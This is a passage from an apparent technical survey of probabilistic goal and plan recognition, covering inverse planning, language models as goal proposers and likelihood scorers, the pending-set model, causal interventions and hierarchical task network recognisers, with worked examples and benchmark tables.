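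Shah and colleagues found that their model matched human judgements better than the same planner without physics, several simple rules, and ChatGPT 5.0, a vision-language model since surpassed by newer ones. The result didn't depend on the exact value of the Boltzmann parameter, and the model also did better than the alternatives under other measures of cost.

Relationships also affect costs and alternatives. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) treats an action as something two people do jointly, and infers their relationship as well as their goals. According to the paper, all inverse planning outside a maze or a grid is difficult because an action is informative only in comparison with what the agent could have done instead. A planner can find these alternatives in a domain it has a description of, but everyday life has no such description, so the recogniser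 must first generate plausible alternatives.

Goal recognition can also be used to guide planning. In *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026), a planner treats its own unfinished plans as if they were another agent's behaviour and continues with the ones that look most directed towards the goal. This method improved on leading planners in standard tests.

The usual tests for planning-based recognisers may make them look more reliable than they are. In four of Ramírez and Geffner's six domains, the hidden agent followed an optimal plan, and later researchers have reused or adapted those problems. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, point out that the test plans all come from similar planning programs and that each goal has only one plan. They generated five different plans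 for every goal and tested a leading recogniser that uses *landmarks*, facts that every plan for a goal must make true at some point. With a tenth of the actions visible, 57 per cent of the recogniser's selections counted as correct if it needed to be right for only one of a goal's five plans, but 13 per cent did if it needed to be right for all five. With every action visible, the figures were 95 and 93 per cent.

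## Using language models to propose goals and score actions

Every recogniser so far needs someone to list the possible goals or plans in advance. Planner-based recognisers also need a formal description of each action and its effects. A modeller can provide both for lettered blocks, and more or less for lane changes, but not for a kitchen, where the same ingredients could make many different meals. Even the highway network leaves out some goals a driver may have for moving right, such as letting an ambulance through, stopping with a flat tyre or looking for petrol.

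*CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a limitation that Bayesian recognisers share, and traces a recent shift towards large language models. By learning to predict enormous amounts of text, these models pick up a lot of information about what people want and how they try to get it.

A language model can propose goals that might explain the agent's behaviour, predict what an agent with a given goal would do, and score an observed action or remark by estimating its probability under each goal. Either the surrounding program or the model itself can then multiply these estimates by the priors and divide by the total.

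A language model may propose the same goal several times in different words, such as "to overtake", "to pass the slow car" and "to get round the lorry". If every proposal gets an equal prior, a goal worded three ways gets three times the prior of a goal worded once, so the program needs to merge duplicates before it assigns priors.

The wording of the question determines whether a language model's score should be treated as a likelihood or a posterior. The answer to "How likely is a driver who wants the exit to move right?" is a likelihood, while the answer to "How likely is it that this driver wants the exit?" is a posterior, which already includes a prior. In the three-node highway example, the posteriors were 0.46 for the exit goal and 0.54 for the other goal. Treating these as likelihoods, multiplying them by the priors of 0.2 and 0.8 again, and normalizing would lower the probability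 of the exit goal to 0.18.

The likelihoods only need to be right relative to one another. *Language and Experience* (2025) describes a program that learns a video game partly from other players' advice. A language model estimates how probable the advice would be if the speaker believed a particular theory of the game. These estimates are not accurate for human speakers, but the program uses only their relative sizes. If the model underestimated the probability of every message tenfold under every theory, the error would cancel, but an error that favoured some theories over others would still bias the result.

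### Programs that apply Bayes' rule themselves

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses a language model only to propose rules the agent might be following, each written as a short computer program. Running a program predicts the agent's next action. With $n$ possible actions, the predicted action has probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and each of the others has $\varepsilon/(n-1)$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and there are five actions, the observed action has a likelihood of 0.9 under a program that predicted it and 0.025 under one that didn't, so a single such step changes the odds between the two programs by a factor of 36. The recogniser reweights the programs as actions arrive, then runs the most probable ones to predict the next action.

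Few human activities can be described by a short program, so most designs also use a language model to supply the likelihoods. *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) does this for conversation. One component proposes three to five intentions the other speaker might have, and a second supplies the likelihood of each new remark under each intention. Bayes' rule then uses these likelihoods to update the intentions' probabilities.

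AutoToM, the program by Zhang and colleagues that chooses which mental variables to use, applies the same idea to a whole network of variables. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, proposes a few values for each hidden variable and estimates each conditional probability. The program discards improbable values and sums the probabilities over the rest as usual.

In one of AutoToM's test stories, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. AutoToM's first network contains only the state of the roses, what Kavya observes and what she believes, and it gives a probability of 0.50 that she does. A network's score is minus the entropy of the answer (its uncertainty, here 0.693) minus a small penalty for complexity (here 0.04), which comes to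 −0.733. This is below the program's threshold of −0.693, so it adds Kavya's goal and her action to the network. These are evidence about her belief, because someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would hardly use roses she believed were damaged.

This scoring rule rewards certainty, whether or not the answer is right. A variable that moved the probability from 0.50 to 0.95 in favour of the wrong answer would look just as useful. Even so, the results are good. These are the percentages of correct answers on three sets of test questions and on all five sets combined:

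| Method | Short stories (BigToM) | Long video and text scenes (MMToM-QA) | Beliefs about beliefs (Hi-ToM) | All five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 82.4 | 44.0 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| AutoToM | 86.9 | 75.5 | 72.5 | 80.9 |
| AutoToM with networks specified by hand | 86.8 | 79.8 | 74.0 | 82.7 |

The same language model answered much better when a program broke the question into small judgements and combined them by Bayes' rule. The gain was small for short stories and large for long scenes and nested beliefs. On the long scenes, AutoToM came close to the 76.7 scored by an earlier inverse-planning program built for that kind of question. Newer language models may benefit less from this method. Zhang and colleagues report that the likelihoods can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar, which is when their accuracy matters most to a recogniser.

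*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict actions. A person and a robot build a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each has a private picture of how the structure should look from their own side, and it has to match both pictures. For each picture the person might have, the model predicts what the person would do. A second request to the model compares these predictions with what the person did, and the result serves as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Inverse planning would instead have to solve a separate planning problem for each picture. Ordinary code still checks whether the robot's proposed moves are physically possible.

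Because the comparison covers the person's whole history, the program can count earlier actions twice. Suppose the odds start even and two actions each favour the correct picture by 2 to 1. The odds should be 4 to 1 after both. But if the second comparison covers both actions and the program multiplies it by odds that already include the first, the result is 8 to 1. Mangalindan and colleagues' formulas, taken literally, have this problem. The program should either score only the new action or apply the whole-history comparison to the original prior.

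In a pilot study with five people, the average belief in the correct picture started at 0.25, since there were four candidates, and rose at each of the two updates. The teams needed 5.2 steps on average, compared with 6.4 when the robot planned with the same language model but did not estimate the person's picture. Everyone finished the task in both conditions. With only five people, a difference of 1.2 steps is weak evidence. A third robot, which learned by practising with a simulated partner, averaged 10.2 steps, but four of the five people gave up on it in frustration, so that figure mostly measures how long they persevered. Mangalindan and colleagues did not compare the language model's predictions with a planner's.

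### Asking the model for the answer

Other designs have the model score how well each goal fits everything observed so far and treat the scores as posteriors. *IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) recognises intentions from video this way. One model proposes candidates, and another picks the best of the top five, with up to 80 per cent accuracy. The second model can't choose an intention that the first left out, so the agent's actual plan can still be missing from the list, although the list is now different for each scene.

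Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues built a kitchen robot that infers which dish a person wants from what they say and do (*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, 2026). For example, a person asks for a sweet, healthy breakfast and fetches oats and fruit. A language model summarises the interaction in a sentence, lists plausible dishes and scores how well each fits the person's words and actions. It repeats this after every step, adding and dropping dishes.

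The robot uses Bayes' rule only when it considers asking a question. For each possible answer, it calculates how its probabilities would change, then picks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most. Suppose it gives oatmeal a probability of 0.8, and a parfait and a smoothie 0.1 each, which is 0.92 bits of uncertainty. If it asks "warm or chilled?", the answer "warm" would leave no uncertainty and "chilled" would leave one bit. "Chilled" has a probability of 0.2, so the expected uncertainty after the question is 0.2 bits. Ghose and colleagues simplify by treating all answers as equally likely, which would give 0.5 bits and make the question look less useful than it is.

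The robot, called BALI, was tested in 967 simulated cooking sessions. In each, a simulated person made one of 30 recipes, but the robot didn't have the list. One of the programs it was compared with, GOOD, does apply Bayes' rule to open-ended goals. For each goal, GOOD has a language model play a user with that goal to find how likely such a user would be to say what the real user said, but it ignores actions.

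| Method | True goal ranked first (% of steps) | True goal in top three (% of steps) | Unnecessary steps per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 49.8 | 87.3 | 11.8 |
| GOOD (words only) | 56.7 | 89.8 | 13.4 |
| BALI without questions | 57.5 | 98.1 | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, small language model | 75.2 | 98.8 | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions, large language model | 78.9 | 98.9 | 3.1 |

Without questions, BALI ranked the true goal first hardly more often than GOOD did. Most of the improvement on that measure came from asking questions, about two per session. Combining words with actions helped more with getting the true goal into the top three and keeping the robot from doing unnecessary things. The comparison can't show whether explicit Bayesian updating helps, because the two programs used different evidence.

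In another version, Ghose and colleagues gave the robot the list of 30 recipes, and BALI's advantage nearly disappeared. Without questions, it caused 1.9 unnecessary steps, compared with 2.1 for an existing recogniser that looked only at actions. With questions, its accuracy was 64 per cent, lower than when it had to propose the goals itself, possibly because a free-text guess is easier to count as correct than a choice from a list. When the robot also had thousands of example action sequences for each recipe, its accuracy with questions rose to 95 per cent. The robot should use that much knowledge of the goals if a modeller can supply it.

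### A direct test against a planning-based recogniser

Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested scoring separately. They gave four language models standard goal-recognition problems written in formal notation. Each problem included the possible actions, the starting state, the candidate goals (14.5 on average) and some of the agent's actions. The test was "zero-shot", meaning that the models had no worked examples or special training. Each model had to give every goal a score, with the scores adding up to 1, list the goals tied for the highest score, and then explain its reasoning. They compared the models with a recogniser that counts how many of each goal's landmarks the agent has achieved.

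An answer counted as accurate if the true goal was among those tied for first place. Precision also took account of the size of the tie, so a correct answer with four goals tied scored a quarter. The figures are percentages:

| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% of actions seen | Accuracy, 50% | Accuracy, 100% | Precision, 10% | Precision, 50% | Precision, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8 | 69.0 | 98.8 | 39.4 | 63.7 | 89.1 |
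| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 76.7 | 96.9 | 27.6 | 54.3 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 78.5 | 14.9 | 32.1 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 36.4 | 44.8 | 16.4 | 22.6 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 24.5 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 23.9 |

When only a tenth of the agent's actions were visible, GPT-OSS returned an average of 4.9 goals and the landmark method returned 1.3, which is the only reason GPT-OSS looks much more accurate at that stage. The landmark method had higher precision until the agent's whole plan was visible. GPT-4o's accuracy barely improved when it saw the rest of the plan. Qwen often returned an empty or meaningless answer.

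The models' explanations show how they spread their belief after a single action that says little about the goal. The examples come from the task of stacking lettered blocks, with about 20 candidate goals:

- The agent put down block D. GPT-4o gave every goal the same score, on the grounds that none of them mentioned D, although several did.
- The agent stacked O on R. GPT-4o's explanation picked out the goals with O on R as better candidates, but its scores were again all equal.
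- The agent picked up P. GPT-4o narrowed 21 goals down to eight and left out the true one.
- The agent picked up O. GPT-4o put a single goal first, though others fitted equally well. It happened to be right.

GPT-OSS was more systematic. When the agent stacked D on E, the model counted how many of each goal's conditions now held and divided by the total for all goals. The best goal had three out of 35, a score of 0.086. This level of uncertainty is sensible, since the cost-difference method would give about 0.09 to a goal that required the action if the action made no difference to the cost of 20 others. But two of the three conditions, that W was clear and E was on the table, were already true before the action, so they are no evidence of what the agent wants. The model then named this goal as the single most likely one, and was right.

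Some of the failures come from the test itself. The prompt didn't mention that the list of actions could have gaps. In one problem, GPT-OSS found that the listed actions could not directly follow one another, and gave all 21 goals the same score. The models also had to write their scores before their explanations. GPT-OSS produced 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, presumably mostly reasoning before the answer. GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200, not many more than GPT-4o's 900. That may be why GPT-OSS, a small model, beat GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's best, and newer models allowed to reason at length might do considerably better. Length alone isn't enough, though, since Qwen produced the most tokens of all.

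### Whether the scores behave as probabilities

A program can ask a language model to predict an agent's actions and then use Bayes' rule to infer the goal, or it can ask the model for the goal directly. The two methods would agree if the model's scores were true probabilities. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested this with a character who chooses between a nearby box of fruit and a basket about 50 steps away. GPT-4o predicted the choice for every combination of beliefs and tastes, then inferred beliefs and tastes from choices. Applying Bayes' rule to its predictions did not reproduce its inferences. The tests date from November 2024 and cover only GPT-4o, but they show that the two methods can disagree about the same agent even when they use the same model.

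Language models can also update by the wrong amount. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compared the change in a model's log odds after it saw evidence with the change implied by the model's own likelihoods. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the two had a correlation of 0.74, but the actual change was on average only 0.46 times the implied one. At that ratio, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by about 3. Larger models came closer, but all the models tested were small by current standards and had been trained only to predict text.

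In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found that language models got worse at updating their beliefs as a game went on. The models had to infer which of two types of opponent they faced. If the first type plays move A 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, each A should multiply the odds of the first type by about 2.7 in every round. The researchers estimated the models' beliefs from their internal activity, and by round ten the agreement between these beliefs and Bayes' rule had fallen to less than half its initial level. The beliefs the models stated in words were usually even less accurate. A program that asks the model for the likelihood of each move separately and does the multiplication itself avoids this decline.

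Recent models can also do the multiplication in Bayes' rule if they reason first. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, had models classify fictional proteins from a series of experiments, using made-up names and random probabilities so that the models couldn't rely on memory. Models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, but modern models that reasoned first calculated the exact posterior and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could also run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

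This mostly answers the objection about arithmetic. But in the protein task, the probabilities linking each class to its experimental results are known, while those linking people's goals to their actions when cooking breakfast are not. A model can apply Bayes' rule correctly to a bad estimate of how often drivers who want petrol move right. Only a comparison with real behaviour would reveal that error. Mangalindan and colleagues leave the calibration of their robot's beliefs to future work.

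Proposing goals is therefore the safest of the three jobs. A far-fetched proposal does little harm if its likelihood is low, but no calculation can recover a missing goal. The landmark method and the kitchen robot's example sequences suggest that likelihoods should come from a planner or data where these exist. Where they don't, a language model's rough estimate may be good enough, as a rough prior often is, unless two goals are close.

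## Following a plan as it unfolds and predicting the next action

Wherever the likelihoods come from, a recogniser that watches an agent continuously has to revise its beliefs after every action. Its user may also care less about the plan than about what the agent will do next. Both jobs require a model of how an agent carries out a plan step by step. Let $h$ be a hypothesis about the agent's goals, its methods for achieving them and how far it has got, and let $o_{1:t}$ be the actions seen so far. The probability that the next action is $x$ is then

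$$P(x_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}) = \sum_h P(x_{t+1} \mid h, o_{1:t})\,P(h \mid o_{1:t})$$

The recogniser computes the probability of the next action under each hypothesis, then averages these probabilities, weighting each by the hypothesis's posterior. In the three-node highway example, a car that has just moved right is staying there with probability 0.71 and overtaking with probability 0.29. Suppose an overtaking driver returns to the middle lane at the next step nine times in ten, and a driver who is staying right does so once in fifty. The probability that the car returns is then 0.71 × 0.02 + 0.29 × 0.9, or about 0.28. Using only the most probable plan would give 0.02. Pynadath and Wellman's lane forecasts are averages of this kind.

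The most probable next action may not be part of the most probable plan. If one of a driver's possible plans has a posterior probability of 0.4 and two others have 0.3 each, and braking is the next step in only those two, the driver will probably brake.

The same probabilities serve as likelihoods when the agent acts and the recogniser updates its beliefs. The recogniser then divides by their weighted total, which is the probability it had already forecast for that action.

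### The pending set

Goldman and colleagues built their 1999 model around the way an agent executes its plans. At the start of an episode, the agent adopts some goals and picks a method for each. These choices determine the *pending set*, the actions the agent could take immediately. When the agent takes one of these actions, that action leaves the set, and any actions whose predecessors are now complete join it. The agent then picks again from the updated set.

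The modeller has to supply the probabilities that the agent adopts each goal, picks each method for a goal, and takes each pending action next. In the examples below, the agent adopts each goal independently with a prior probability of 0.5, and chooses at random among methods and among pending actions. Goldman and colleagues present these settings as simplifications that a modeller can replace, but their rules require the agent to use only one method per goal.

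Their space-station operator has a library of three goals:

| Goal | Method | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| More power | Generate power | Open panel 1, then start generator B |
| More power | Cut consumption | Open panel 2, then shut off two experiments in either order |
| More oxygen | Generate oxygen | Open panel 1, start generator B, then start the oxygen generator |
| More oxygen | Cut oxygen use | Open panel 3, then seal off the science module |
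| Higher temperature | Only one | Check the temperature, then raise the thermostat |

Geib, Maraist and Goldman (2008), in *A New Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on String Rewriting*, write the probability of a complete explanation as a single product. If the explanation contains goals $G_i$ and method choices $m_j$, and the agent could have taken any of $n_k$ actions at step $k$, its weight is

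$$\prod_i P(G_i) \times \prod_j P(m_j) \times \prod_k \frac{1}{n_k}$$

The posterior of a goal is the total weight of the explanations containing it, divided by the total weight of all explanations. This formula has no factor for the goals the agent did not adopt. The 1999 figures include one, which matters with priors of 0.5 because an explanation with one goal would otherwise start with twice the weight of an explanation with two. When every goal is rare, these factors are close to 1, so omitting them makes little difference.

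### Two goals with the same first step

In the smallest of Goldman and colleagues' examples, goal $p$ requires the actions $a$, $b$ and $c$ in that order, and goal $q$ requires $a$, $d$ and $e$. The agent may have either goal, both or neither, and each of the four cases has a prior of 0.25.

The agent does $a$. This rules out an agent with neither goal, who would have done nothing. In each of the other cases $a$ was the only pending action, since an agent with both goals does it once for both plans. The three cases therefore remain equally likely, at 1/3 each. Goals $p$ and $q$ each appear in two of them, so each goal has probability 2/3.

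An agent who wants only $p$ must now do $b$, one who wants only $q$ must do $d$, and one who wants both is equally likely to do either. The predicted probability of $b$ is therefore 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2.

| Agent's goals | Probability after $a$ | Chance of doing $b$ next | Probability if the agent does $b$ | Chance of doing $c$ after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only $p$ | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Only $q$ | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | – |
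| Both | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If the agent does $b$, it must want $p$, and the probability of $q$ falls from 2/3 to 1/3. The predicted probability of $c$ is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6.

Goldman and colleagues explain the fall in the probability of $q$ by saying that $p$ now accounts for $a$. That would only return the probability to its prior of 1/2, because an action that $p$ fully explains is no evidence about $q$. It falls further because the agent didn't do $d$, which an agent who also wanted $q$ would have done at this point half the time.

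The figure of 2/3 for both goals also depends on how common the goals are. If each had a prior of 0.1, its probability after $a$ would be 0.53, and an agent would seldom have both. Seeing $b$ would then reduce the probability of $q$ to 0.05. When goals are rare, the model behaves much like Kautz's rule of assuming as few plans as possible.

### When the recogniser acts for the agent

In the same example, suppose the recogniser sees $a$, guesses that the agent wants $p$, and does $b$ itself. The log of completed actions is $a$, $b$, as before, but the second entry provides no information about the agent.

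The theory behind this comes from Pearl (1994), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but someone who sets the barometer to a low reading learns nothing about the weather. Pearl writes the second case as $do(x)$, to distinguish holding a variable at the value $x$ from seeing that it has that value. In a causal Bayesian network, an intervention on variable $i$ removes that variable's factor from the joint probability and leaves the others as they were:

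$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid do(x_i)) = \prod_{j \neq i} P(x_j \mid \text{parents of } x_j)$$

Intervening on a variable amounts to cutting the arrows into it. The intervention can still affect variables downstream, but it provides no evidence about the variable's usual causes.

In the plan model, the pending set is the usual cause of an action. Goldman and colleagues therefore use one rule for actions the agent picks from the pending set and another for actions the recogniser does itself, which do not depend on the pending set. When the recogniser does $b$, it leaves out the third column of the table above, so the three cases stay at 1/3 each, and $p$ and $q$ both stay at 2/3.

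The intervention does change the agent's options. Once $b$ is done, $c$ is pending for an agent who wants $p$. The forecast for $c$ is the sum of 1/3 for the agent who wants only $p$ and 1/3 × 1/2 for the one who wants both, which is 1/2. The forecast for $b$ was also 1/2 before the recogniser stepped in.

It matters who did $b$ only because the recogniser doesn't know the agent's goals. Given those goals, the agent's pending set would be the same whoever did $b$.

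A recogniser that ignored the distinction could mistake its own action for evidence about the agent's goals. After doing $b$, it would assign probability 1 to the agent wanting $p$ and predict $c$ with probability 5/6, which would be a good reason to do $c$ as well. If the agent then did $d$, it would conclude that the agent wanted both goals. A recogniser that treated $b$ as an intervention would give $p$ a probability of only 1/3, because an agent who wants only $q$ was certain to do $d$ and one who wants both was not.

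*Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes the same error in sequence models, such as language models, that choose actions by predicting what comes next. The error, which the paper calls a delusion, is that the model treats its own actions as evidence about the task. The paper proposes the same remedy, which is to treat those actions as interventions once the model has taken them.

The 1999 rules don't cover the agent's reaction. An operator who sees a program do something unwanted will probably undo it or complain. Either reaction would be strong evidence about the operator's goal, but the model has no action for undoing a step.

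### Evidence from a step that does not come

When the operator has opened panel 1 and started generator B, the power and oxygen goals are still equally likely. For oxygen, the next step would be to start the oxygen generator. Instead the operator checks the temperature, then raises the thermostat. Goldman and colleagues' model gives these probabilities:

| Latest action | More power | More oxygen |
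|---|---|---|
| Start generator B | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Check the temperature | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Raise the thermostat | 0.83 | 0.31 |

The last two actions have nothing to do with power or oxygen, but they are evidence because the operator chose them when the oxygen step may have been available. If the operator wants power and a higher temperature and has already generated the power, only the temperature check is pending, so its probability is 1. If the operator wants oxygen and a higher temperature, two actions are pending, so the check has a probability of 1/2. Seeing the check therefore doubles the odds of the first explanation against the second, and seeing the operator raise the thermostat doubles them again. The probabilities in the table change less than this because the operator may want both power and oxygen, or may be pursuing one of them by the other method.

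By the same reasoning, a missing step is weak evidence when the agent has many other actions pending, so a busy operator's failure to start the oxygen generator is weak evidence about what the operator wants. If $n$ unrelated actions are pending besides the expected one, each observed action other than the expected one multiplies the odds of the unfinished plan by $n/(n+1)$. This factor is 1/2 with one unrelated action and 0.9 with nine, in which case it would take about seven such actions to halve the odds.

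According to Goldman and colleagues, earlier recognisers could not make this inference because they could not represent an action that had not happened *yet*. They could leave open whether it had happened or state that it never would.

The strength of the evidence depends on how the agent picks from the pending set, and most people do not pick at random. Suppose an operator partway through one job continues with it nine times in ten before starting another. An operator generating oxygen would then turn to the temperature check only one time in ten, so the check would favour the power explanation by 10 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. Goldman and colleagues suggest another refinement, in which an action becomes more likely the longer it has been pending. That would also make an action's long absence stronger evidence. However, their model counts time in actions, so an operator who does nothing for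 ten minutes provides no evidence.

A missing step is evidence against a plan only if the recogniser would have seen that step. This model also assumes that the agent never drops a goal, so it can't distinguish an operator who began to generate oxygen and stopped when the level recovered from one who had never wanted oxygen. *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment* (Geib and Goldman, 2003) added a way to recognise that an agent has given up a goal. The difference matters less for a program that offers help, since neither operator wants the oxygen generator started. It matters more when someone has been interrupted and should be reminded to finish.

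### Several plans at once

If the operator opens panel 1 and then checks the temperature, no single goal explains both actions. The model assigns probability 1 to the goal of raising the temperature and 0.66 each to the power and oxygen goals, since at least one of them must explain opening the panel. For the next action, it assigns 0.47 each to starting generator B and raising the thermostat, and a combined 0.05 to opening panel 2 or 3, because the operator may be pursuing a third goal by a method that hasn't started.

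This forecast is much more definite than the beliefs about the goals. The recogniser can't distinguish the power goal from the oxygen goal, but both plans continue with generator B, so a program designed to help can start the generator without first determining which goal the agent has.

The temperature check also changes the probability that the recogniser should assign to the first action. The operator chose all the goals at the start, so the check was already pending when the operator opened the panel. Opening the panel was therefore one of at least two options, and its probability was at most 1/2. Geib and colleagues point out that whenever observations reveal a new goal, the recogniser has to enlarge the pending sets at all the earlier steps.

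Geib and colleagues don't use the usual sentence-parsing methods on sequences of actions, even though a plan library looks like a grammar, mainly because agents interleave their plans. A person may switch between looking after a small child, doing the laundry and cleaning the kitchen within the same hour, whereas speakers don't interleave the words of separate sentences.

Some actions don't belong to any larger plan. For example, operators with nothing else to do often glance at their instruments. Goldman and colleagues let the modeller mark an action as one that the agent may do for its own sake. Suppose that in a given period an operator wants a higher temperature with probability 0.05, and always checks the reading before raising it, but also glances at the reading for no particular reason with probability 0.25. If there are no other goals, the operator checks the temperature with probability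 1 − 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.29, and the chance that an operator who has checked wants to raise it is 0.05 / 0.29, or about 0.17. A model without idle checks would give a probability of 1, and a program that therefore raised the thermostat after every check would be wrong about five times in six.

Context affects the forecast through the goals. To keep their spacewalk example simple, Goldman and colleagues assume that the operator wants more power if and only if there is a spacewalk to prepare, which has a probability of 0.5. These are the forecasts for the very first action:

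| First action | Spacewalk unknown | Spacewalk certain |
|---|---|---|
| Open panel 1 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Open panel 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

Opening panel 2 becomes twice as likely because only the power goal calls for it. The probability of opening panel 1 rises by only a third, since an operator who wants oxygen may open it anyway. Given that there was no spacewalk, the forecast would be 0.19 for panel 1 and zero for panel 2.

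### A hierarchical model with a world state

The 1999 model needs a complete plan library and can't check whether a pending action is physically possible, because it has no world state. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 hierarchical recogniser keeps the idea of choosing from a set of available actions but gets its plans from a planner. The planner uses a *hierarchical task network*, which describes how each large task breaks down into smaller ones and specifies the preconditions and effects of every basic action.

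Let $g$ be the goal and $s_0$ the starting state. The model's three stages become three factors, for breaking the goal down into a set of basic actions $N$ with some constraints on their order, carrying them out in a particular order $\pi$, and making the observations $o$:

$$P(o, \pi, N \mid g, s_0) = P(N \mid g)\,P(\pi \mid N, s_0)\,P(o \mid \pi)$$

The first factor, $P(N \mid g)$, is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices of method, which follow the Boltzmann rule.

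For the order, let $A_t$ be the actions available at step $t$. An action is available if the agent has completed all its predecessors and its preconditions hold in the current state. The agent picks one at random, so a plan of $k$ actions has probability

$$P(\pi \mid N, s_0) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} \frac{1}{|A_t|}$$

This is the pending set again, with a check that each action is possible. For the observations, the recogniser averages over the number of steps that the agent may have completed:

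$$P(o \mid \pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{k} P(t \text{ steps done} \mid \pi)\,P(o \mid \text{first } t \text{ steps of } \pi)$$

In the earlier example, the operator wants more power and cuts consumption with probability 0.27 or generates power with probability 0.73. The recogniser sees every action, and so far it has seen only panel 2 open. The three-step plan for cutting consumption has four equally likely stopping points, including the start, so the likelihood is 0.27 × 1/4, or 0.067. The order of the two experiments doesn't affect this figure, because both orders begin with opening the panel.

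For larger tasks, the recogniser can't add up every plan. Zhang and colleagues follow Ramírez and Geffner in using only the best plan of each kind. They divide the probability of the best plan that fits the observations by the probability of the best plan overall:

$$P(o \mid g, s_0) \approx \frac{P(o, \pi^+, N^+ \mid g, s_0)}{P(\pi^{\text{base}}, N^{\text{base}} \mid g, s_0)}$$

In the example, the numerator now includes only one order for the experiments, so it is 0.27 × 1/2 × 1/4, or 0.034. Dividing by 0.73, for generating power, gives 0.046 instead of 0.067, which is close enough for most purposes.

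As with Ramírez and Geffner's formula, the approximation can be much worse when a task has many equally good methods. If the observations fit only one of ten equally good ways to make a starter, the factor of 1/10 for that choice appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

The ratio corrects a fault in the earlier recogniser from *Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2018), which returned whichever goal had the shortest plan containing the observed actions. Suppose the shortest plan for one goal has four steps, but the shortest that includes those actions has six. The shortest plan for another goal has seven steps and already includes them. The earlier recogniser would choose the first goal because six is less than seven. But the actions fit the second goal better, because an agent pursuing the first would be following a plan two steps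 longer than necessary. If the probability of a plan falls by a factor of $e$ with every extra step, the ratio favours the second goal by about 7 to 1.

### Actions that fit no plan

Zhang and colleagues also tested how the earlier program handles an action that doesn't belong to the agent's plan. In a kitchen problem, the program correctly recognised that the agent was making spaghetti carbonara. When the researchers added one action, putting milk into another pot, the program inferred that the agent was making both carbonara and vanilla pudding. When they instead added putting spaghetti into a third pot, the program found no answer because no plan in the hierarchy could include that action at that point.

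Zhang and colleagues address this by letting the agent mix unrelated actions into the plan. These join the available actions at the second stage, and the rest of the model stays the same. Suppose making soup consists of picking up an onion, chopping it and cooking it, in that order. Only one action is available at each step, so this sequence has a probability of 1. If the agent also picks up a plate after chopping the onion, the probability falls to 1/8, because the plate was available from the start and the agent had two options at each of the first three steps. The plan also has five possible stopping points instead of four. Together, these two changes make the observations ten times less likely if the goal is soup, but soup remains possible. The researchers prove that with a planner that supports such insertions, every extra action lowers the likelihood without reducing it to zero, provided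 the agent could physically have carried out the whole sequence.

The size of the penalty is somewhat arbitrary. If the agent had picked up the plate first, the same calculation would have reduced the likelihood by a factor of only 2.5, although a plate is no more relevant to soup at the start than in the middle. The model also has no parameter for how often people do irrelevant things. In Goldman and colleagues' model, an action done for its own sake has a prior, which a modeller could estimate by watching operators. This seems better for known distractions, such as glancing at an instrument, but someone has to list them in advance.

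Zhang and colleagues had no planner that could insert actions, so they could not run their own program on the altered carbonara problems. Only the proof supports its advantage over the earlier program on these problems.

### Results on the kitchen and Monroe problems

The main test used meals made from 5 starters, 30 main dishes and 5 desserts. Every meal includes a main dish, which gives 1,080 possible goals. All goals had equal priors, and all methods had equal costs, so the Boltzmann preference for cheaper methods played no part. The program generated up to five candidate goals, those with the shortest plans that fitted the observations, and ranked them. Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler likelihood based only on the extra cost of including the observed actions. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each answer included the true goal when the program saw every action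 up to a given point:

| Recogniser | First 20% of the plan | First 40% | First 60% | First 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier program, single answer | 6.0 | 32.6 | 80.9 | 91.5 |
| Extra cost only, top answer | 6.0 | 32.6 | 80.9 | 91.3 |
| Three stages, top answer | 10.5 | 44.0 | 75.5 | 80.3 |
| Extra cost only, top three | 12.7 | 56.0 | 95.8 | 98.9 |
| Three stages, top three | 19.8 | 71.8 | 97.4 | 96.3 |
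| All five candidates | 22.3 | 72.9 | 99.8 | 100 |

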